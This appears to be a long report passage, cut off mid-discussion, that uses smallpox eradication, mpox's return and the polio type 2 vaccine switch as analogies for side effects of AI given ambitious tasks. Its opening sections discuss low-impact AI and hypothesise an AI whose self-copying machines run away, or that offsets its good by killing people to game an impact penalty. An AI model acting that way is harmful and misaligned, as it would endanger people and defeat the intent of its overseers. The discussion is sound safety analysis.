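# The side effects of successful large-scale interventions, and what they suggest about AI systems given ambitious tasks

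## Why past successes matter for AI systems given large tasks

Large-scale interventions, such as vaccination campaigns, spraying programmes and the spread of new crops, are deliberate attempts to change life for millions of people at once. Some of those run by governments and charities in the twentieth century did most of what their organisers wanted, but also had unintended effects. Some of these effects were welcome, others did serious harm, and a few took decades to come to light.

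In the 2010s, AI safety researchers took up a version of the same problem. They asked how someone could give a very capable AI system a task as large as ending a disease and keep it from damaging other things along the way.

One proposal is the low-impact agent, an AI system that does its task while changing as little else as possible. In the usual design, the designers subtract an impact penalty from the system's reward. The penalty is proportional to how far the system moves the world from a baseline, often the state the world would be in if the system did nothing.

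Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for an online encyclopedia, explains the appeal of low-impact AI with the example of a system told to paint all cars pink. A careless system might use microscopic machines that copy themselves, and these might keep copying after the last car was pink. A low-impact agent would have a reason to avoid this even if nobody had told it that runaway machines are bad, because the copying is a large change that the paint job does not need. The alternative, a list of forbidden harms, would be long, and every entry would depend on human values. The list would also omit any harms its writers had not thought of, and such omissions become more likely as the system gains the ability to affect new things.

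The idea of changing "as little else as possible" suits a task like painting cars, because nearly everything else in the world can stay as it was once the paint is dry. But curing cancer is itself an enormous change and brings others with it, since people who would have died go on living, working and using resources for decades. For this task, "as little else as possible" has no clear meaning until someone decides which of these changes count as part of the cure.

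### What belongs to the task

According to Arbital, a cancer cure should be free to cause some changes, such as patients noticing that they are well, hospital incomes falling, and the world's population rising above what it would otherwise have been. But it should not copy itself and consume the biosphere. The size of a change does not separate the two cases, since a larger world population is also a very large change.

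A system penalized for every change would have a reason to undo the good it had done, for instance by killing as many people as the cure had saved so that the death rate stayed level. This is called offsetting, or acting to cancel earlier effects, and it is harmful when it cancels the good the task was meant to do. Exempting everything that follows from the cure is no better, because that would also exempt the spread of a cure that copies itself.

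The intended effect is the change the task is meant to bring about, here the end of cancer. A task consequence is a further change that follows from the intended effect however it is achieved, such as the larger population. A side effect is any other change, good or bad, that the intended effect didn't require and that another way of doing the task might have avoided. The self-copying cure's damage is a side effect, because a cure that stayed inside the patient would have ended cancer without it.

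The test is whether the change would still have happened if someone had done the task another way. Arbital suggests a similar idea, using the example that most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, while very few end with machines eating bystanders. It then raises doubts about the idea. If the task is to shut down a nuclear power station, people want the system to strongly favour releasing no radioactivity, rather than aim for a typical amount of trouble.

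Whether an effect counts as a task consequence or a side effect depends somewhat on how the task is described. A cheap pill would probably lower hospital incomes, but an expensive cure that only hospitals could give might raise them. For historical cases, the classification also depends on whether another affordable method existed at the time.

The three terms don't depend on whether a change is good. The fall in a hospital's income is a task consequence even though its owners may hate it. Arbital supports this separation on the grounds that low impact is attractive for its simplicity, which is lost if an agent must first learn which changes are acceptable and which are bad. For past campaigns, the separation has a more practical use, because it lets us ask whether a harm came from the goal or from the method. Limits on an AI system's methods could at best prevent harms that come from the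 method. If a harm comes with the goal, people have to prepare for it or choose a different goal.

### Unanticipated, unintended, undesired

In his classic 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton named five reasons why deliberate action has unintended effects.

The first cause is ignorance, which Merton did not attribute to carelessness alone. People who have to act cannot devote all their time and effort to research, and some outcomes depend on so many small circumstances that nobody could have predicted them. The second cause is error. People misread their situation, choose the wrong action or carry it out badly. Merton particularly stressed the habit of assuming that whatever worked before will work again when conditions have changed.

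Merton called the third cause the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the first result so much that they do not consider later ones, even though they may be able to foresee them. Basic values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which made its followers rich and therefore less inclined to deny themselves.

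The last cause is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes the behaviour it describes. Merton thought Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had helped to spread labour organisation, which then slowed the process Marx had forecast. Warnings about side effects can work this way too. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks mistaken afterwards, and anyone counting good and bad forecasts will wrongly count it as a bad one.

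More research can reduce ignorance and some kinds of error. It does much less to counter immediate interest and basic values, because people acting on them may already have the facts. Similarly, an AI system that knows far more than any human planner should make fewer mistakes out of ignorance, but knowledge alone gives it no reason to care about an effect that its task leaves out.

Merton noted that unanticipated results need not be unwelcome. Unintended results, in turn, can be anticipated. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a painkiller that makes patients drowsy. The doctor does not intend the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. A patient who had been sleeping badly might even be glad of it. Expecting an effect, intending it and wanting it are separate matters, and people can differ on whether they want the same effect.

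For past campaigns, expectation is the hardest of these to establish, because people revise their accounts afterward. They can claim they intended what happened, like the rider Merton recalled who was thrown from a horse and declared that he was simply dismounting. Planners can also make the opposite excuse, that nobody could have known. To guard against both, this report counts an effect as foreseen only if someone involved, or a published source, described it before it happened, whether or not anyone acted on it.

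### Forecasting from past cases

Most people forecast the results of a plan by studying the plan. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the internal approach in *Intuitive Prediction* and argued that it tends to make forecasts too hopeful. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike, the weather holds and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high. If there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 10% chance, the chance that something goes wrong is about 65%. People rarely appreciate how quickly these chances accumulate, and when they allow for delay, they usually allow too little.

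In the external approach, which later writers call the outside view, the forecaster sets aside the details of the plan and starts from what happened to similar projects. These past projects, called a reference class, must be similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to help forecast it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting for large construction projects. The forecaster picks the class, works out the distribution of its outcomes, and then places the new project within that distribution.

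Reference class forecasting, which estimates a project's cost from the results of similar past projects, was first used in practice on a planned Edinburgh tram line in 2004. The line's promoters had a base cost of £255 million and added a quarter for risk and optimism, which made about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Arup instead used the British government's figures for past rail projects. Adding 57% to the base cost would have covered the overrun in four out of five of those projects, and the same addition brought the tram line's estimate to £400 million.

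The city later built a different stretch of tramway, with a budget of £498 million that its planners called 90% certain. The line opened three years late and cost £776 million, an overrun of 52% after inflation, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018). The inquiry itself put the cost higher, at £835.7 million, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, even though the line stopped short of its planned terminus. So even the outside view may have been slightly too optimistic, though it was much closer than the planners' own analysis.

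The planners listed 237 risks, ran simulations and brought in outside reviewers, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier judged their risk management typical of its time. The weakness was that they examined little beyond the plan itself. Asking an AI system to list everything that could go wrong with its own proposal has the same weakness, however long the list. Flyvbjerg also points out that promoters competing for funds have an incentive to understate costs, so a better forecasting method helps little if they do not want an accurate forecast.

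It is unclear how far this applies to a task that nobody has done before. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a forecast with little or no past data behind it. For some problems of this kind, they suggested comparing a different quantity, such as the percentage by which each project ran over budget. That percentage depends on how realistic planners are, so it can be compared even when the technologies are too different for their costs to be compared directly.

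No AI system has ended cancer, so there is no record of the side effects of one doing so. But there are records of well-meant human programmes that had powerful tools and wide support, and got most of the way to a very large goal. These successes are a better comparison than failures because the worry about a very capable AI system is what else will happen if its tools work, and a failed programme mostly shows what happens when tools don't work.

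Past interventions can't give us the probability that an AI system given a large task will cause side effects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the usual minimum for a reference class at 20 to 30 projects, side effects can't be expressed as percentages the way overruns can, and human campaigns and AI systems may not belong in the same class at all. A handful of cases is more like a set of analogies. As Andrews points out, an analogy is only as strong as its relevant similarities, less the differences that count against them, and people do better to weigh several than to rely on one. Several cases can at least show what kinds of side effects planners tended to miss, and whether the problem was a lack of warnings or how people responded to them.

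### Four questions for every case

Most of the evidence comes from five human campaigns: the eradication of smallpox, the effort to eradicate polio, the use of DDT against malaria, the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, and the tube wells that supplied drinking water to rural Bangladesh. There is also a recent case in which AI did the work. The campaigns differ in tools, decade and degree of success, so comparing them requires asking the same four questions about each.

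1. What did the campaign achieve?
2. What else happened?
3. Who foresaw it, and when?
4. What did anyone do about it?

The achievement comes first because it is easy to overlook once the harms are discussed, and because "success" can mean anything from eradicating a disease to suppressing one that later returned. Good effects count as much as bad ones under the second question, which is also where the distinction between task consequences and side effects matters most.

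Answering the third question requires knowing when a warning was given, who gave it and who received it. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kahneman and Tversky warned of this hindsight fallacy, and a dated document is the best protection against it. A paragraph in a specialist journal meets the definition of foresight, but it may never have reached anyone with the power to change the plan.

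The fourth question is what planners do once they know of a danger. They may change the method before they start, watch for the harm and respond when it appears, accept it for the sake of the goal, or do nothing. Accepting a harm and ignoring it can look the same from outside, and often only the planners' own documents show whether they weighed the harm.

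## Smallpox eradication and the return of mpox

Smallpox was a viral disease whose severe form killed about 30% of the people who caught it and left many survivors scarred or blind. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to end it, smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million of them. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. The Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication confirmed in December 1979 that the disease had been eradicated, and WHO's member states declared it eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the countries where smallpox was common paid roughly two thirds of that.

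The success has lasted. WHO kept a register of rumoured cases and investigated 131 of them between 1980 and 1986, according to *Post-eradication Operations*, a chapter of its official history of the campaign. Most were chickenpox, measles or mistakes in the press, and none was smallpox.

Eradication also let countries stop vaccinating. The vaccine contained live vaccinia virus, a milder relative of smallpox, and it killed about one in every million people who received it for the first time. The Global Commission advised every country to stop vaccinating anyone except a few hundred researchers at special risk. At the end of 1980, 52 countries still vaccinated routinely. Three years later only Albania and France did, and both stopped in 1984. Armies took longer to stop, and some newly vaccinated recruits infected people at home with the vaccine virus.

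Smallpox would still be extinct if vaccination had continued, so stopping vaccination was a separate choice. By the test in the previous section, the results of stopping are side effects, including a very welcome one, the end of vaccine complications. But the classification is a close call, because the chance to stop vaccinating was a main reason to eradicate smallpox instead of just controlling it.

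### Protection against a second disease

The smallpox virus is an orthopoxvirus, as are vaccinia, cowpox and monkeypox. These viruses are so similar that exposure to one can often protect a person against the others, an effect called cross-protection. This is why vaccinia worked as a vaccine against smallpox, and why it also protected people against monkeypox.

The monkeypox virus lives in wild animals in the forests of West and Central Africa, and people can catch it from them. The disease it causes, which WHO now calls mpox, looks much like smallpox. In August 1970, doctors in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, found the first human case in a nine-month-old child they had suspected of having smallpox. The child was the only member of the family not vaccinated against smallpox (Sklenovská and Van Ranst, 2018, *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection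 in Humans*).

Two estimates of how well smallpox vaccination protects against mpox, made decades apart with different methods, roughly agree. *The transmission potential of monkeypox virus in human populations* (Fine and colleagues, 1988) compared infection rates in Zaire among people with and without vaccination scars, and found about 85% protection. *Role of community and sexual contacts as drivers of MPXV clade I* (Murayama, Asakura and colleagues, 2026) used the ages of more recent patients to estimate that people born in the vaccination era were about a quarter as susceptible as those born later, which means about 74% protection.

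Smallpox vaccination also protected people against mpox, a benefit nobody had planned. When vaccination stopped, people who were already protected largely stayed protected, but new generations grew up without any protection.

### The forecasts of 1980 to 1988

In its 1980 final report, the Global Commission expected monkeypox cases "perhaps to show some increase as smallpox vaccination ceases and immunity wanes". It still advised countries with monkeypox to stop vaccinating, because the disease was rare and spread poorly between people, and the vaccine could kill. As a precaution, the Commission recommended a special surveillance programme until 1985, followed by a new assessment.

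WHO concentrated the surveillance in Zaire. A plan for mobile teams to visit every health station quarterly had failed for lack of resources, so WHO relied on hospitals and clinics instead. It trained staff from 154 of them, in forest areas with about 5 million inhabitants, and offered a reward of about $90 to anyone who reported a case. Reported cases in Zaire rose from 39 in 1982 to 84 in 1983. *Post-eradication Operations* attributes the increase since 1980 mainly to better searching.

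*Human monkeypox* (1983), a review of the 57 cases known by then, reported that about 10% of unprotected people in close contact with a patient at home caught the disease, compared with 25–40% for smallpox. It concluded that monkeypox was "not a public health problem". From 1981 to 1986, the WHO programme confirmed 338 cases and 33 deaths, and the longest chain of person-to-person infection had four cases.

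In March 1986 a WHO committee reviewed the evidence, decided that monkeypox was clearly not a serious public health problem, and recommended that WHO phase out its surveillance and research. At the same meeting it concluded that the world no longer needed WHO's reserve of smallpox vaccine, which was enough for some 300 million people and cost about $24,000 a year to store and test.

The committee was right about the cases seen so far, but the Commission was concerned about what would happen as immunity declined. In 1986 most people over the age of about six still had some immunity, so five years of surveillance could measure the current risk but provided much less evidence about the risk once vaccinated people were a minority.

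Using data from Zaire for 1980–1984, Fine and colleagues predicted that animals would keep infecting people with mpox, and that outbreaks would become larger and longer as protection from smallpox vaccination declined. But they predicted that the virus would not persist in human populations even if nobody had been vaccinated. They supported the decision to stop vaccinating and wanted surveillance to continue. By the time their paper appeared, in September 1988, the WHO committee had already advised winding down surveillance.

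### What happened after the surveillance

Reported cases fell sharply once the intensive surveillance stopped, and Sklenovská and Van Ranst found no reports for 1993 to 1995. The disease had probably persisted, because an outbreak in central Zaire in 1996 and 1997 produced more than 500 suspected cases, though many turned out to be chickenpox. In *Outbreak of human monkeypox, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996 to 1997*, Hutin, Williams and colleagues (2001) noted that the end of vaccination had left more people susceptible, but they still described the virus as spreading too poorly among humans to sustain itself.

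The best measurement of the increase, which Sklenovská and Van Ranst summarise, came from a surveillance programme run by the epidemiologist Anne Rimoin and colleagues. Between 2005 and 2007 the programme found 760 laboratory-confirmed cases in nine health zones of the Congo. About 92% of the patients were born after mass vaccination ended. In one zone, Kole, the yearly rate had risen about twentyfold since the 1980s, from 0.7 to 14.4 cases per 10,000 people. The true increase may have been larger, because this programme had less money and fewer staff than the one in the 1980s.

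Published totals of mpox cases depend heavily on what counts as a case, so comparing the same place at two dates is much more reliable than comparing totals. *The Rise of Mpox in a Post-Smallpox World* (McQuiston, McCollum and colleagues, 2025) gives about 1,620 reported cases in five African countries from 1970 to 2015, while *The changing epidemiology of human monkeypox* (Bunge, Hoet and colleagues, 2022) gives more than 10,000 suspected cases in the Congo alone from 2000 to 2009.

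Lost immunity may not explain the whole increase. McQuiston and colleagues also point to population growth, settlement in forests, and hunger that leads people to eat more wild animals. Sklenovská and Van Ranst put immunity in the affected parts of Zaire at 60% or more in the 1970s and early 1980s. If it was 60%, losing it all would have multiplied infections caught directly from animals by at most about 2.5, other things being equal. The rest of a twentyfold increase would have to come from longer chains of human infection, more contact with animals, or differences in how the two programmes searched for cases.

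### How a small change made outbreaks much larger

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each patient infects. If one person catches mpox from an animal, that person infects R others on average, and they infect R² more. The expected size of the outbreak is therefore 1 + R + R² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1.

Murayama and colleagues applied this to clade Ia, the branch of the virus that has circulated in Central Africa for decades. They began with an earlier estimate that R in the Congo was 0.82 in 2015. As the vaccinated generation became a smaller share of the population, R rose by 9.8%, to 0.90 in 2024. The expected size of an outbreak rose from 5.6 people (1/(1 − 0.82)) to 10 people (1/(1 − 0.90)).

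An increase of less than 10% in R made the average outbreak about 80% larger. At an R of 0.95 the expected size would be 20 cases, and at 0.99 it would be 100. The formula breaks down at 1, and above 1 an outbreak can keep growing until immunity, changes in behaviour or a vaccine stops it.

Clade Ia has behaved as Fine and colleagues predicted, with larger outbreaks that still die out. Murayama and colleagues found no evidence that human spread alone sustained a large clade I outbreak before 2023. The prediction has not been fully tested, however, because Congolese people over about 45 still have some protection and R is still approaching 1. McQuiston and colleagues also cite a model that conflicts with it, putting R for clade I at 2.1 when 40% of people are immune. If that were right for ordinary contact, large outbreaks sustained by human spread should have appeared much earlier.

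### A route the forecast did not include

The first global outbreak came from the other main branch of the virus, clade II, which is native to West Africa and usually milder. In 2018, Sklenovská and Van Ranst wrote that nobody had documented its spread from person to person. But according to McQuiston and colleagues, later genetic analysis suggests that it had probably been spreading between people in Nigeria since about 2016, when only about 10% of Nigerians had ever received a smallpox vaccine.

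In 2022 mpox subclade IIb spread to more than 110 countries, mainly through sexual contact between men. WHO declared an international emergency that July and ended it in May 2023. From September 2023 another subclade, Ib, spread through the eastern Congo. Early investigators in the mining area of Kamituga found many sex workers among the patients. The subclade reached neighbouring countries, and WHO declared a second emergency, which lasted from 14 August 2024 to 5 September 2025.

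Murayama and colleagues tested whether sexual contact could explain the difference between clades Ia and Ib. They kept their clade Ia model of ordinary contact and added sexual contact among a small, highly active group. The combined model gave an R of about 1.5 in the two Kivu provinces, where clade Ib first took hold. Sexual contact accounted for about 42% of that R. Without it, R would be 1.5 × 0.58, or about 0.87, and the outbreaks would die out.

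In the model, R in Burundi was only 1.08, and sexual contact accounted for about 16% of it. Without sexual transmission, R would fall to about 0.91. This small share was enough to push R above 1 because ordinary contact had already brought it close, partly as a result of declining immunity.

On this account, the 1988 forecast was right about the kind of spread its data described but wrong about the future of the disease, because a second route of transmission appeared. Researchers in the 1980s may have missed this route because about 86% of their patients were children under ten and most adults had been vaccinated. Vaccination gave researchers little chance to see how easily the virus could spread through sex among unprotected adults.

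The model behind this explanation relies on a survey of contacts in Zimbabwe and assumes that clade Ib spreads through ordinary contact just as clade Ia does. It fits the ages of patients well, but this can't rule out that the virus has become better at infecting people. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025*, combined published estimates and found that R for clade I rose from 0.71 in 1970–2017 to 1.23 after 2023. For clade II it rose from 1.11 in 2017–2021 to 2.66 in the 2022 outbreak. The studies behind these averages differ widely and don't separate a change in the virus from a change in the people it reached.

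Lin and colleagues estimate that changes in behaviour and vaccination together prevented about 55% of cases in the 2022 outbreak, although the figure varied a lot between places. Many men had heeded the warnings and reduced their sexual contacts, and cases in Europe and North America began to fall before most people at risk could get a vaccine. Many observers concluded that the virus had run out of people to infect in a small group. As with Merton's self-defeating predictions, the response to the warnings made the danger look smaller than it was. Lin and colleagues think the observers' mistake may have delayed vaccine supplies to Africa when the disease surged there in 2024.

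### Mpox in 2026

Mpox is still spreading. Between January 2022 and March 2026, 144 countries reported 181,164 confirmed cases and 492 deaths, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO)'s *Epidemiological Update* (2026). allAfrica (2026) reports 65,784 cases and 264 deaths from the start of 2025 to the end of July 2026. Madagascar has had the largest outbreak since December 2025, with 3,436 cases by mid-August. In the Americas, cases have been rising since late September, and countries there reported 3,269 from January to November, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *PAHO urges heightened surveillance as mpox cases rise in the Americas* (2026).

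In Europe, mpox remains concentrated among men who have sex with men. They made up about 90% of recent patients with known details, according to *Surveillance of mpox in the European Union/European Economic Area (EU/EEA)* (2026), from the EU's disease control agency, ECDC. In Madagascar, the disease affects both sexes and all ages.

These counts are too low, and surveillance is weakening again. WHO's *Mpox* (2026), a situation report from June, warned of declining surveillance and of delays in the Congo, where health workers were busy with an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a relative of Ebola. Confirmed deaths also omit many people who were never tested. McQuiston and colleagues report a death rate of nearly 5% among tens of thousands of suspected cases in the Congo, which would mean at least a thousand deaths, though some of those patients probably had chickenpox.

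Mpox kills far fewer people than smallpox did, even with a generous allowance for missed deaths. That does not settle whether the experts of the 1980s handled the risk well, because they could have kept the benefits of eradication and still done more about monkeypox. Their two main options were to continue vaccinating in the affected areas and to continue surveillance.

The case for continued vaccination is weak. Vaccination would have caused serious complications every year to prevent a disease that was then very rare. The old live vaccine is also dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and HIV was already spreading in Central Africa before doctors had identified it. HIV has since made mpox much deadlier. Among 114 people in the Americas who died with mpox and whose HIV status was known, 111 had HIV. The forecasters of 1980 couldn't have allowed for HIV's effect on either the vaccine's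 safety or the deadliness of mpox.

Surveillance was cheaper and carried no medical risk, and the people who forecast larger outbreaks had asked for it. It might have revealed the rise in mpox cases in the Congo years before Rimoin's team did. Whether it would have prevented the 2022 outbreak is less clear, since WHO's most intensive work was in Zaire and the outbreak had its roots in Nigeria. When the planners of polio eradication later withdrew one strain of vaccine, they too had to decide how long to keep watching for the disease it had prevented.

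In *Human monkeypox* (2020), Simpson, Heymann and colleagues, including Fine, called the disease's return an unintended consequence of smallpox eradication. The increase in cases was foreseen, but the virus's ability to sustain itself among people came as a surprise.

### The remaining virus

The smallpox virus survives in laboratory freezers. Seventy-five laboratories held samples in 1975, when WHO began asking them to destroy their stocks or hand them over.

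An accident in England in 1978 made this more urgent. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox less than a year after the last natural case and died. Investigators traced the virus to a laboratory in the building where she worked, but how it reached her is still disputed. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived.

By December 1979 only seven laboratories still had the smallpox virus, and by the end of 1981 only four did. South Africa was one of the last to give it up. Its officials feared that the country's political isolation would make it hard to diagnose a suspected case without their own samples. They destroyed the stock in December 1983, after a British researcher supplied harmless fragments of the virus's DNA to use instead. Since 1984 the only two official collections have been at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and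 in Russia, first in Moscow and later in Siberia.

In March 1986, the WHO committee advised destroying these as well. It reasoned that DNA fragments would be enough for diagnosis and for the archives, and that no remaining research justified keeping live virus. WHO's member states later set a deadline of June 1999 but postponed it. In 2002 they allowed research to continue without setting a new date, and both collections still exist.

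Supporters of keeping the official smallpox stocks argue that researchers need live virus to test new drugs, vaccines and diagnostics. Opponents answer that every year of storage brings some risk of theft or another accident like the one in Birmingham. WHO inspectors sometimes found problems even in high-security laboratories with well-trained staff. Destroying the official stocks would not remove every danger, because someone may hold undeclared or forgotten samples. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at a US government research campus near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. An impact penalty might count against eradication because it is supposed to be irreversible, but people could still undo it with the surviving virus.

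The campaign's success has made a release of the virus more dangerous. In the 1970s an outbreak would have occurred in a largely vaccinated population, but by 2020, Simpson and colleagues estimated, more than 70% of the world's people had no protection against smallpox. This lack of immunity makes the virus more attractive as a weapon, even though a release could also hurt the attacker's own side. In 1980 the Global Commission recommended that WHO keep a reserve of vaccine for 200 million people in case of unforeseen emergencies. The 1986 committee thought such a reserve unnecessary.

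Governments later took the threat more seriously, and the United States spent two decades preparing for a smallpox attack. No attack has come, but the preparations produced reliable tests and a safer vaccine, whose virus does not multiply in the body. Both were ready when mpox spread around the world in 2022. Tecovirimat, an antiviral drug for smallpox, was less useful, showing no clinical benefit for patients with clade I mpox in a trial in the Congo.

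The new vaccine was also slow to reach the places where mpox was most common. McQuiston and colleagues note that wealthier countries held stocks of it while countries with the virus in their wildlife had barely used it. WHO didn't add the vaccine to its approved list, which United Nations agencies rely on when they buy vaccines, until September 2024, a month after declaring the second emergency. By June 2026, 18 African countries had used mpox vaccines against outbreaks, but Madagascar was still running out of doses.

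## Polio eradication and the withdrawal of one vaccine strain

Polio is a viral disease that mostly affects young children. The virus multiplies in the gut, usually without symptoms, but sometimes it reaches the nervous system and causes permanent paralysis. The virus has three types. Type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, and type 2 about one in 2,000.

WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, when the disease was paralysing about 350,000 children a year in more than 125 countries. WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and other partners run the campaign as the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). Cases have since fallen by more than 99.9%, and more than 20 million people who would otherwise be paralysed can walk, according to Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*. Wild poliovirus type 2 last appeared in 1999 and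 wild type 3 in 2012. Only type 1 still spreads in the wild, and Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only countries that have never been free of it.

The campaign has struggled to complete eradication. Afghanistan had 42 wild cases in 2026 by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had 11 cases by the end of November (Khan, *11th polio case of 2026 reported from K-P's Khyber district*, 2026). That makes at least 53 wild cases worldwide, compared with 52 in 2025 and six in 2021.

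Viruses descended from the vaccine now cause more polio cases than wild viruses do. By 11 August, WHO (2026) had counted 112 vaccine-derived cases for the year and 18 wild ones. Of the vaccine-derived cases, 80 were type 2, whose wild form no longer exists.

### How a vaccine virus becomes dangerous again

The oral polio vaccine contains live polioviruses that the virologist Albert Sabin weakened in the 1950s. A child swallows a few drops, the viruses multiply in the gut, and the child develops immunity in both the gut and the blood. For some weeks the child also sheds vaccine virus, which can infect siblings and playmates and immunise them too. This helped the campaign where vaccinators could not reach every child. The vaccine is also cheap, and volunteers can give it without needles.

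Only a few mutations keep the vaccine virus weak, and it can lose them as it multiplies. Occasionally this happens in a vaccinated child or a close contact and causes paralysis. The vaccine that contained all three types of poliovirus paralysed about 200 to 400 people a year in this way.

Much larger outbreaks are possible when few people are immune. The vaccine virus that a child sheds soon runs out of people to infect in a well-vaccinated town, but in a poorly vaccinated one it can pass from child to child for months, until it spreads and paralyses as readily as the wild virus. Virologists then call it a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

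Researchers can estimate how long a vaccine-derived poliovirus has been spreading, because it gains about ten mutations a year in one well-studied gene. A type 2 virus discovered in the Philippines in June 2019 had 64 mutations in that gene. Researchers estimated that it had been spreading since March 2014, more than five years before its discovery.

The alternative to the live vaccine is an injected vaccine made of killed virus. The killed virus can't spread or regain its strength, so vaccine-derived polio is a side effect of the live vaccine only. The injected vaccine protects well against paralysis but does much less than the live vaccine to stop the virus from infecting the gut. Egypt, where more than 95% of children receive routine vaccines, had type 2 virus in its sewage for about two years from 2020, but no children were paralysed. The injected vaccine also costs more, needs trained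 staff and might not have ended wild polio in the poorest countries.

### Reasons for removing type 2

By 2015, type 2 polio survived only because of the vaccine, whose type 2 component still protected children against it. Type 2 accounted for more than 97% of the 686 cases of circulating vaccine-derived polio since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral* (2015), a notice of the planned switch from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Removing the type 2 component seemed likely to end the type 2 cases.

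Withdrawing the type 2 strain would also leave every child born afterwards without gut immunity to type 2, much as the end of smallpox vaccination left new generations open to mpox. If one country kept using the old vaccine, the type 2 virus in it could spread to neighbours whose children no longer had this protection. So all 155 countries and territories that used the oral vaccine replaced it within the same two weeks of April 2016 with a version containing only types 1 and 3. This became known as the switch.

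The planners knew that some type 2 virus would still be circulating. They forecast three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba et al., 2020) notes that the forecasts approached zero after four years and assumed that health workers would control every outbreak quickly.

Other modellers studied the danger that a clinic might use leftover vials of the old vaccine by mistake. In *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation*, Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson (2016) simulated how the chance of an outbreak depended on the amount of vaccine used, the time since the switch and how many people were still immune. Researchers had thus identified the basic problem, which is that the same vaccine virus becomes more dangerous as immunity declines.

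GPEI had also set conditions for going ahead. Molodecky and Sutter later checked them against what had happened by April 2016.

| Condition | Position at the switch |
|---|---|
| Wild type 2 is eradicated | A global commission confirmed this in September 2015 |
| No vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak persists | Nigeria reported one in the last days of April, and others were spreading undetected |
| Every country gives at least one dose of injected vaccine | GPEI had about half the doses it needed, and 20 countries started late |
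| Routine vaccination rises by 10% a year in the highest-risk countries | It did not |
| A stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine is ready for outbreaks | GPEI had secured 519 million doses, after first planning for 750 million |
| All countries have enough of the new oral vaccine | They did |

Early reviews concluded that countries had largely met the conditions, but Molodecky and Sutter found that five of the eight formal prerequisites had not been met. Hindsight explains part of the difference, because some outbreaks were still undetected in April 2016 and the evaluators proposed their own standards where the original plan gave none. The shortage of injected vaccine, however, was clear by 2015, and GPEI went ahead anyway. The plan called for a delay of at least a year if a persistent outbreak turned up during a set period in 2015, but it had no equally clear rule for a vaccine shortage.

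### From four countries to more than fifty

For two years the results looked good. Only four countries had known type 2 outbreaks, and Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs quickly with repeated vaccination campaigns over large areas. *The Switch From Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine in the South-East* (Bahl, Hasman and colleagues, 2017) described the work in 11 Asian countries as a success, and most of that region stayed free of type 2.

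Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not stop their outbreaks. Between May 2018 and April 2019, type 2 paralysed 84 people in seven countries. The next year it paralysed 544 in 21 countries, and the year after more than 1,000 in 24.

By the spring of 2024, vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus had reached 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks. From January 2010 to the switch, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries. Molodecky and Sutter call this a tenfold increase, but the period after the switch was somewhat longer, so the increase per year was about eightfold. WHO's counts for 2025 and the first part of 2026 bring the total to more than 3,600.

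Most infections went undetected. At one case of paralysis per 2,000 infections, 3,300 cases imply more than 6 million infected people. At the same rate, about 2,000 people have typically caught type 2 by the time the first child is paralysed, so a response triggered by that case starts late.

### The remedy started new outbreaks

The stockpiled vaccine contained the same live type 2 virus that countries had just withdrawn. Health workers had little choice but to use it, because the injected vaccine was scarce and could not by itself reliably stop the virus from spreading. A campaign could end an outbreak if it reached nearly every child over a wide area, but if it missed many children, the vaccine virus spread among them and sometimes caused another outbreak. The vaccine virus could also spread to neighbouring areas where nobody was vaccinating.

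Molodecky and Sutter counted 26 separate type 2 outbreak strains in the Congo over eight years, 22 of which came from vaccine used there. The Congo stopped about 70% of its strains, but new ones kept emerging. In Nigeria, all 14 strains came from vaccine used in the country. One that emerged in July 2020 paralysed more than 760 people in 15 countries.

These risks and the limited supply gave officials reasons to use less vaccine. GPEI's original guidelines called for at least five rounds of vaccination, each aimed at two million people or more. By mid-2017 it had halved both the number of rounds and the number of people targeted. The smaller campaigns missed much of the spread. Between May 2019 and April 2020, 42% of detections were in areas that recent campaigns in the same country had left out.

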